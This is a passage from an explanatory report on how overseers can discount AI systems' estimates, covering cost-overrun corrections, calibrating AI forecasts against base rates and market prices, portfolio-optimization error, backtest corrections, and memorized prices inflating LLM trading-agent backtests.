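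Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI prepared guidance of this kind for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. For rail projects, it recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost to leave a 50% chance of an overrun, and 57% to leave a 20% chance. Planners in Edinburgh estimated that a second tram line would cost £255 million, or about £320 million with their own allowance for surprises. Adding the recommended percentages to the £255 million gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

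An overseer could use the same approach for the cost of an AI's project, which the earlier examples treated as known. If the AI ranks projects by estimated profit, it will favor projects whose costs it has underestimated as well as those whose value it has overestimated. Suppose the $20 million project has an estimated cost of $9 million, and similar projects run over by 40% on average. The expected cost is then $12.6 million, above the discounted value of $8.5 million.

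An increase based on past projects' overruns already allows for selection, optimism and exaggeration, because those projects were also selected. This works only if the new project was selected in a similar way. A company that used to build half of its proposals and now has an AI pick the best of 10,000 can't rely on its old overruns.

Like any flat correction, the 40% is probably too small for suspiciously low estimates and too large for cautious ones. Planners who know about it can also lower their estimates to offset it. The overseer therefore does need to know what caused past overruns to judge whether the correction will keep working.

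### A discount for one AI research proposal

Now suppose the $20 million project is research. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes a new way of training the company's demand-forecasting system and predicts how much the change will help. The overseer has no record of how such proposals turned out, so has to use one from elsewhere.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, carried them out, and asked five models to predict the results. To compare different tasks, they measured each change's effect in standard deviations of the actual results on that task. Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variance in the results.

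They also found that every model underestimated large changes. When they fitted a line predicting Opus 5.5's forecasts from the actual results, its slope was 0.61. The overseer should still lower a large predicted improvement by about a fifth. The overseer has only the forecast, and the line predicting results from forecasts has a slope of 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. For the other four models, the same calculation gives slopes between 0.62 and 0.72.

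Even 0.80 is probably too high for real proposals. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the changes make the results worse, so that they could also study failures. This made the true effects vary more than they would among proposals that are all meant to help, and more variation makes a prediction look more reliable.

The calculation for the company's project needs these assumptions, and only the one about errors has data behind it:

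- An improvement of one standard deviation is worth $10 million, so the $20 million estimate corresponds to a prediction of two.
- The average proposal changes nothing.
- Opus 5.5's errors are as large as they were in the tests by Bansal and colleagues, which used small problems that ran in minutes.
- The true effects of real proposals have half the variance of those in the tests.
- One improvement in four disappears when the company uses it in practice.

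If v is the variance of the true effects, with v = 1 in the original tests, the share of the prediction to keep is:

0.61v / (0.61²v + 0.39)

The 0.39 is the variance of the model's errors around the fitted line. The table shows how much the result depends on v.

| Variance of true effects (v) | Share kept | Value if the improvement lasts | Value after allowing for failures in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
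| 1 | 80% | $16.1 million | $12.0 million |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 53% | $10.6 million | $8.0 million |
| 0.25 | 32% | $6.4 million | $4.8 million |

With the assumed inputs, the project is worth $8.0 million, a discount of 60%. An overseer who used the 17% suggested by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas would estimate its value at $3.4 million, even before allowing for failures in practice. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which record the overseer uses. The gap doesn't measure how much the models have improved, because the two studies measured different things.

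If introducing the new system would cost $9 million, the company should not go ahead on the prediction alone. But the true effect is still very uncertain, and a research idea is often cheap to test. An experiment that measured the effect almost exactly would have about a 41% chance of changing the decision. It would be worth about $1.3 million, so the company should run it if it costs less than that.

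## Evidence from forecasting

Some recommendations depend almost entirely on one forecast. Suppose the project pays $21 million if a regulator approves a new product and nothing if it doesn't. The AI estimates that the project is worth $20 million because it puts the chance of approval at 95%. If regulators approve only 20% of similar products, the overseer has to decide how far to trust the 95%.

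In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found that people mostly fail to shrink their predictions toward what usually happens. In one experiment, they told some people that a set of personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The first group put the chance that a sketch described an engineer at 50% on average, and the second group put it at 55%. One sketch contained nothing relevant to the man's job, so the right answers were 30% and 70%, but the typical answer in both groups was 50%. The same people answered correctly when they were given no sketch.

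Experienced forecasters made the same mistake. Kahneman and Tversky also studied Israeli army officers who predicted how candidates would do in officer training. The officers knew that such predictions correlated with the results at only about 0.2 to 0.4. Their predictions should therefore have been only 20% to 40% as spread out as the actual grades, but they were just as spread out, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

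### Shrinking a probability

Shrinkage works better on log-odds than on probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 19. New evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. If r is the base rate, p is the AI's forecast and b is the share of the distance to keep, the discounted log-odds are:

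log-odds(r) + b × [log-odds(p) − log-odds(r)]

Suppose the AI's past forecasts show that the overseer should keep 70% of the distance:

1. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94, and the log-odds of 20% are −1.39.
2. The distance between them is 4.33, and 70% of that is 3.03.
3. Adding 3.03 to −1.39 gives 1.64, which is a probability of about 84%.

The project is then worth $17.6 million. The AI's forecast implied evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 76, and the correction reduces that factor to about 21.

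The table shows the results for other forecasts, with the same base rate of 20%.

| AI's forecast | Keeping 70% of the distance | Keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 83% |
| 95% | 84% | 69% |
| 80% | 64% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 5% | 8% | 10% |

The overseer should also set a maximum probability, because the AI occasionally blunders. If 5% of the AI's most confident forecasts rest on a misread question and carry no information, that maximum should be 96% (0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 20%). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a survey of people who entered bots in a tournament. Among the prizewinners, bots that kept their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48.

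### Estimating the share from a calibration record

A calibration record lists past forecasts and their outcomes. To estimate b, the overseer puts each forecast and its base rate into the formula and finds the value of b that makes the actual outcomes most probable. If all the questions have the same base rate, the overseer can instead run a logistic regression of outcomes on the forecasts' log-odds, which forecasters call Platt scaling. The slope is b, and the regression also corrects for a constant tendency to overestimate the probability of yes.

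Estimating b precisely takes a long record of forecasts. If the AI's forecasts have a standard deviation of about 2 in log-odds around the base rate, an estimate of b from 100 forecasts has a standard error of about 0.15. The right answer for the product could then plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 95%. With 1,000 forecasts, the range narrows to between 78% and 89%.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five AI models, without web search, on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability above 90%, the event happened 70% of the time. When it gave one below 10%, the event happened 19% of the time. Those groups contain only 20 and 36 forecasts, but a logistic regression on all ten of Nel's groups also suggests overconfidence. It estimates b at about 0.48, with a standard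 error of 0.09, and adjusts a 95% forecast to 76%.

The overseer also has to know what the AI's number means, because a correction fitted to misread numbers would be useless. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was yes, but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, even though 60% of the events didn't happen. The number was probably its confidence in its own answer, whether that was yes or no. When its numbers above 90% are read as probabilities of yes, the events happened only 34% of the time. When the same numbers are read as confidence in its own answer, it was right 72% of the time.

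### When an average is too moderate

Shrinkage can be the wrong correction for an average of several forecasts. Suppose three analysts start from the 20% base rate, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each says 50%, so their average is 50%. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds by 64 and get 16 to 1, or 94%. If the analysts had all read the same report, 50% would be right.

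Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why average forecasts often need to move away from 50%. One reason is that each forecaster has only part of the information. The other is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. A forecaster who should say 95% can be too low by up to 95 points but too high by only 5, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Using the median avoids this problem, and averaging log-odds arguably does too.

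Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) show in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that the right adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. They call this adjustment extremizing. An earlier version of the paper proves that when some forecasters know more than others, a small adjustment is more likely to help than to hurt.

A correction that makes an average forecast more extreme should move it away from the base rate, not from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. The choice of reference point can change the direction of the correction. Suppose the average forecast for the product is 40%, the base rate is 20%, and the overseer multiplies the forecast's distance from the reference point, in log odds,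 by 1.73. The forecast falls to 33% if the reference point is 50% and rises to 58% if it is the base rate.

### Many runs of one model

An AI system may run the same model ten times and report the average. Suppose each run deserves a share b on its own, and the errors of any two runs, in log-odds, have a correlation of ρ. If the log-odds follow normal curves, the average of K runs deserves this share of its distance from the base rate:

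b × K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The table applies this to ten runs that average 95%, with b at 0.7 and a base rate of 20%.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Share of the distance | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 84% |

As the number of runs grows, the share approaches b/ρ. So if ρ is above 0.7 here, the overseer should still shrink the average, however many runs it includes.

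Runs of one model probably have highly correlated errors, because they share training and often find the same articles. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses the same fraction, K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ], to calculate how many independent forecasters K copies of a model are worth. Ten copies of a small Llama model were all correct or all wrong much more often than if their errors had been independent. Using different models may not help much. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches.

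*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) measured how much averaging several runs of an AI forecasting system improves its accuracy. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Single runs scored 0.1182, and averages of ten runs scored 0.1140. These figures imply that averaging an unlimited number of runs would have scored about 0.1135, so variation between runs accounted for only about 4% of the single-run score. The rest came from errors that the runs shared and from the unpredictability of the events.

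Even so, Alur and colleagues improved the score to 0.1076 by moving the averages away from 50%, multiplying their log-odds by √3 (about 1.73). They explain that each run was too cautious, for example giving 60% to an event that deserved 85%. In the formula, b was above 1, so the average needed extremizing even if the runs had little separate information.

Nel found the opposite. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models too cautious, while Nel suspects that it makes them overconfident. Web search may explain part of the difference. On 64 live questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it, and a score worse than 0.25 requires some confident mistakes.

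Neither result gives the overseer a value of b for a new system. Most of Alur and colleagues' improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, so it is weak evidence about how to correct a forecast of 95%, which their rule would raise to 99.4%. When they fitted the correction to a different set of questions, they got only a little over half the improvement. If the AI reports averages of ten runs, the overseer should estimate b from past averages of ten runs on similar questions.

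### How accurate AI forecasters are

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. The best AI models at the time did worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the limitation. In an early 2026 tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, professional forecasters were still slightly ahead (Metaculus, 2026).

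Market prices are hard for AI systems to beat. The ForecastBench benchmark gives many of the AI systems it tests a recent market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts made this way and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had repeated that price. No entry demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of entries tested. Without the price, the benchmark's own simple models did barely better than always forecasting 50%.

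Some newer models may forecast slightly better than prediction markets. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with market prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each beat the market, but by at most 0.0076 on the Brier score. By contrast, every model that Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested in *ForecastGym* did worse than the market on 144 questions from September 2026. These models all read the same stored search results. Switching to another search provider's results changed a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. A calibration record may therefore stop being useful when an AI's search tool changes, even if the model stays the same.

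### Forecasts that disagree most with the market

Suppose the AI compares its forecasts with market prices and shows the overseer only the largest disagreements. The optimizer's curse applies to these forecasts too, so they will be worse than the AI's average record suggests.

The overseer can correct for this by using the basic formula with the market's log-odds as the prior mean. τ is then how far the best possible forecast typically lies from the market's, and s is the typical size of the AI's errors. If τ is 0.4 and s is 0.8, B is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.64), or 0.2, so the overseer should move only a fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the AI's.

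If the AI checks 1,000 markets, the largest amount by which its forecast exceeds the market's will average about 2.9 in log-odds, of which 2.3 is error. If the market's probability for that event is 50%, the AI's will be 95%, but the actual chance is about 64%. If the event is the regulator's approval, the project is worth $13.5 million instead of $20 million.

The right share may also change with the size of the disagreement. Gu and colleagues measured how often models were on the right side of the market price. This rate fell steeply for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 as the disagreement grew, so an overseer who saw only their forecasts furthest from the market price would see many of their worst. The rate stayed roughly level for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus, but they rarely disagreed with the market by more than 15 percentage points.

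The market's certainty also matters. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 points, it was on the right side 81% of the time if the price was between 40% and 60%, but only 20% of the time if the price was above 90% or below 10%. In that second group, its forecasts were also much less accurate than the market's.

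That 20% still suggests that Claude's forecasts contained some useful information. The market prices in these cases were all above 90% or below 10%, so a forecast that differed by 20 points had to give the unlikely outcome a better chance than the market did. The market gave those outcomes less than a 10% chance, but they happened about 20% of the time. Moving slightly toward Claude's forecast might have helped, but adopting it outright made things much worse. This evidence is weak because the 81 forecasts include repeated forecasts on the same markets.

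Timing also affects how much to trust the AI. Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but none did just before it closed, when prices already reflected most of the news. In cases where models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread. An overseer who sees a large disagreement should therefore first check whether the AI has missed recent news.

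### Tests of blending the two

Alur and colleagues tested blends of their AI system's forecasts with market prices, using 322 markets at five dates each. The market alone scored 0.111 and the AI alone 0.126, while the best blend scored 0.106 (lower is better). That blend gave the AI a weight of 33%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%. It would combine an AI forecast of 95% and a market price of 60% into a forecast of 72%. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that blending helped in markets on whether particular words would come up in companies' earnings calls.

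Other tests found no benefit. In Tao and colleagues' test, the market alone scored 0.176. Giving the AI a weight of 20% worsened the score to 0.179, and 50% worsened it to 0.189. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) blended betting odds with a conventional statistical model for 2,660 Italian football matches, and the blend scored exactly the same as the odds alone. An overseer without a record of both the AI's forecasts and the market's should therefore stay close to the market price.

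Such a record should include the price at the time of each forecast. In Dominus's data, prices on the day forecasts were due scored 0.077, while prices from ten days earlier scored 0.084, so an AI that only looked up the latest price would appear to beat the older one. The record should also show whether the AI saw the price before answering. If it did, its forecast may already combine the price with its own evidence, and blending in the price again would discount that evidence twice.

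## Evidence from portfolio choice

Errors do more damage when an AI divides money among many investments than when it picks one project. An overseer who picks the project with the highest estimate may overstate its value and still choose well. A program that builds a portfolio uses the size of every estimate to decide how much to invest in each asset, so errors distort the whole allocation as well as its predicted return.

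Most programs that choose portfolios use mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 and which finds the best trade-off between expected return and risk. Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. The optimizer puts the most money into assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risks, and these estimates are the most likely to be too favorable.

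DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example. Two assets each have a true return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best split is half and half. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimizer recommends putting 635% of the money into it and −535% into the second, which means selling borrowed shares of the second to buy more of the first. The portfolio appears to earn 14.4% but really earns 8%, with a standard deviation of 26% instead of 20%. Banning such short sales would limit the damage, because the optimizer would then put everything into the first asset, which is almost identical to the second.

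The problem grows with the number of assets. Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. Suppose the best possible portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of S, and the investor knows every risk and correlation but estimates the returns of N assets from T years of data. The optimized portfolio will then have roughly these Sharpe ratios:

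- Promised: √(S² + N/T)
- Delivered: S²/√(S² + N/T)

With S at 0.5, 25 assets and ten years of data, the optimizer promises about 1.7 and delivers about 0.15.

### Bayes-Stein shrinkage

In 1986, Philippe Jorion proposed shrinking the estimates of assets' expected returns toward a common value, using a version of the James-Stein estimator for portfolios. Multiplying every estimate by the same fraction instead would lower the portfolio's predicted return without changing how the money is divided among assets.

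Suppose a company has $200 million to invest in four funds. From ten years of data, its AI estimates that two funds will earn 12% a year more than cash and the other two 4%. Each fund's returns have a standard deviation of 20%, and the funds are uncorrelated. The optimizer puts 37.5% of the money into each of the first two and 12.5% into each of the others, for a promised gain of 10%, or $20 million a year. Jorion's method corrects this as follows:

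1. Find the portfolio with the lowest risk, ignoring expected returns. Here it is an equal split, and its estimated return of 8% is the target.
2. Measure how far the estimates lie from the target compared with the noise. For uncorrelated funds with equal risk, this distance D is the sum of the squared gaps, divided by the variance of returns and multiplied by the number of years. Here it is 10 × (4 × 0.04²)/0.2², or 1.6.
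3. Calculate the weight on the target. The textbook section *Prior information* gives Jorion's formula as (N + 2)/(N + 2 + D), which is 6/7.6, or 79%.
4. Keep the remaining 21% of each gap. The estimates become 8.8% and 7.2%.
5. Run the optimizer again. It now puts about 28% into each of the first two funds and 22% into each of the others.

With the new estimates, the AI's original split would earn $16.8 million. The full method also adjusts the estimated risks, but this example does not.

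Even this correction may be too weak. If all four funds were equally good, chance alone would produce a D of 3 on average, so a D of 1.6 gives no sign that they differ. Yet Jorion's formula still keeps a fifth of the differences, and with 25 equally good funds it would keep nearly half. This fits what DeMiguel and colleagues found in real data, where the weight on the target was only 31% to 66% and the portfolios still relied too much on past returns. Herold and Maurer (2006) cite some earlier studies in which the method did better than ordinary optimization and others that could not confirm this.

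### Equal weighting

DeMiguel and colleagues used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 ways of optimizing a portfolio with the simplest alternative, putting an equal amount in each asset. Each month, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, built the portfolios and recorded the next month's return. The table shows annualized Sharpe ratios for ordinary mean-variance optimization on three of the datasets. In the first column, the optimizer had the whole period's data in advance.

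| Dataset | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| International stock indexes | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 1.86 | −0.01 | 0.61 |

None of the 14 methods consistently beat equal weighting, and the published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), reaches the same conclusion. The Bayes-Stein portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weights on every dataset but one, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. The methods that did best mostly ignored expected returns and banned short sales. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that ordinary optimization would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights for a portfolio of 25 US assets, and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, for 50 assets.

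Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) reply that the problem is estimating expected returns from short recent samples. They find that optimized portfolios usually perform better when the inputs are simple but sensible. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, 2019) find that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing. Both replies are largely compatible with DeMiguel and colleagues, who also blame errors in expected returns far more than errors in risk. The dispute is about whether investors can estimate expected returns better than past averages do.

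*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) explains part of equal weighting's success. If one common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks average out, equal weighting approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. The paper also finds that mixing equal weights with an optimized portfolio can do better when there are few assets relative to the amount of data.

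Claims that a portfolio rule beats equal weighting can themselves suffer from the optimizer's curse, because researchers may publish the rules that won on the datasets they tried. To avoid this bias, Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* proposes comparing such rules with equal weighting across many datasets instead of a few, and applies the test to 13 of them.

### The best of many backtests

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices. Over T years, the error in a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years. If an AI tests 100 independent, worthless strategies on five years of prices, the best one will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average.

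*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) describes one of two corrections common in finance, which reduces the Sharpe ratio itself. Suppose the best of 100 strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. A single worthless strategy would have a ratio at least that far from zero about 0.08% of the time. The simplest version of the method multiplies this probability by the number of strategies, which gives 8%, and then finds the Sharpe ratio that would have an 8% probability in a single test. That ratio is 0.78, so the reduction, or "haircut", is 48%.

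Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) instead compares the result with the best score that luck would be expected to produce. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gives the formula for this threshold:

√V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here N is the number of strategies, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 100 worthless strategies and five years of data, the threshold is 1.13. The deflated ratio is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the threshold would score below the observed result. The usual pass mark is 0.95.

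The table compares the two for the best of 100 strategies over five years, assuming normally distributed daily returns.

| Measured Sharpe ratio | After the Harvey-Liu haircut | Haircut | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 87% | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 48% | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 25% | 0.97 |

The haircut is smaller for stronger results. The deflated ratio is a stricter test than you would expect from its pass mark, because if all 100 strategies were worthless, the best would pass only about 0.15% of the time.

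Calculating an expected profit requires a prior, so neither figure is one. Suppose the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 made $20 million a year in the backtest, and that the true Sharpe ratios of such strategies average zero after costs, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The basic formula keeps 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20), or 31%, of the backtested profit, which is $6.2 million. The haircut would leave $10.5 million. The haircut and the deflated ratio are for overseers without a reliable prior, since an overseer who has one doesn't need to count the strategies.

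Gencay had GPT-4.1 write 100 strategies for large US stocks and tested them on prices from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, but its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, just short of passing. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% from holding the stocks. Four years is a short test, so the strategy's true Sharpe ratio could plausibly be anywhere from −0.80 to 1.14.

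### Why published predictors decay

Finance researchers have published many company characteristics that seemed to predict stock returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 of them. Compared with the period each original study covered, returns from investing based on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

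Readers of the published article can't have caused the first drop, so it mostly reflects statistical bias. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on that bias, since some investors may have found the pattern before publication. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the predictor and whose trades removed that profit. A predictor expected to earn $20 million a year would on average have earned $14.8 million before publication and $8.4 million afterward.

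Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, applied shrinkage to 156 published predictors and estimated that statistical bias accounted for only 12% of the original returns. The bias was small because the predictors' returns differed from one another far more than noise could explain, so τ in the basic formula was large compared with s.

Shrinkage corrects only the statistical part of the overestimate. The rest depends on how many other investors find the same opportunity, and an AI model that many firms use could recommend it to all of them at once.

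### Trading agents before and after their training data end

A language model adds another problem, because its training text may describe what happened during the backtest. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. It compared six months of 2021 with six months of 2024, chosen so that the market rose by almost the same amount in each (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 period.

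Memory is a plausible cause. In the same study, GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered more than 85% of questions about past prices and market events. But the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from memory, because a later period also brings different market conditions, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. None of the 18 studies of trading systems they reviewed fully documented the models' possible exposure to the test period or corrected for the number of configurations tried. FinMem, one of the five agents in *Profit Mirage*, had originally used the risk setting with the highest return in its own test, so some of its later decline could be selection bias.

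*DatedGPT* (2026) runs a cleaner test by keeping the trading period fixed and comparing models trained only on text available at the time with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, though a third family of models did not improve. This is better evidence that models' memory of later events inflates backtests, but most of the effects are smaller than the drops in *Profit Mirage*.

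A model can also remember prices without using them. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022. Its answers correlated at 0.69 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Yet its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' real names than when Wang hid them.

Wang tested six models in 91 runs across three market periods. No run produced a statistically significant return beyond what the agent's exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. The agent's trades did about as well as buying or selling a random stock from the same sector on the same day. In the 2026 period, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1% with names hidden, while the market returned 12.1%. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar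 results for ten models trading Chinese stocks under disguised names and dates.

*TradingMoE* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a system that beat the comparison methods in simulated trading from April to June 2026. The underlying model was released before then, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. But an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has a standard error of about 2, so even an excellent result would be weak evidence of skill.

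### Why shrinkage can't remove memory

The basic formula assumes that errors average zero and shrink with more data. But the AI's memory of past years biases backtest results in one direction, and extending the backtest over more years it remembers doesn't reduce that bias.

Suppose the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 has no value, and the whole $20 million comes from prices the AI remembers. After a five-year backtest, the basic formula gives a discounted estimate of $6.2 million. If the AI extends the backtest to 20 years it remembers and gets the same Sharpe ratio, s falls from 0.45 to 0.22 and the discounted estimate rises to $12.9 million. The extra data make the overseer more confident in the $20 million figure, even though the strategy is worth nothing.

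Corrections for the number of strategies tried don't help either. Gencay deliberately built a strategy that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, and it did even better on the years set aside for testing. Holding back part of the data doesn't help if the model has memorized that part too.

The inflation varies too much for an overseer to measure it once and subtract the same figure in every case. In Wang's test of memory for 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for a small Llama model. Hiding names and dates helps. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues asked ten models to identify disguised stocks and dates, the best one got both roughly right in only 1.5% of cases. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that disguised text can still contain subtler traces that a model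 could recognize.

Later information can also enter through the backtest itself. Wang tested a simple rule that trades on earnings headlines. It gained 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, because it could trade at the day's closing price on news published that evening. When the backtest showed the rule each headline only from its actual publication time, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

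The safest evidence comes from trading after the period covered by the model's training data, but it accumulates slowly. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of results to be clearly distinguishable from luck. If the $20 million strategy kept its Sharpe ratio of 1.5 through one year of such trading, the basic formula would value it at $1.7 million based on that year alone.
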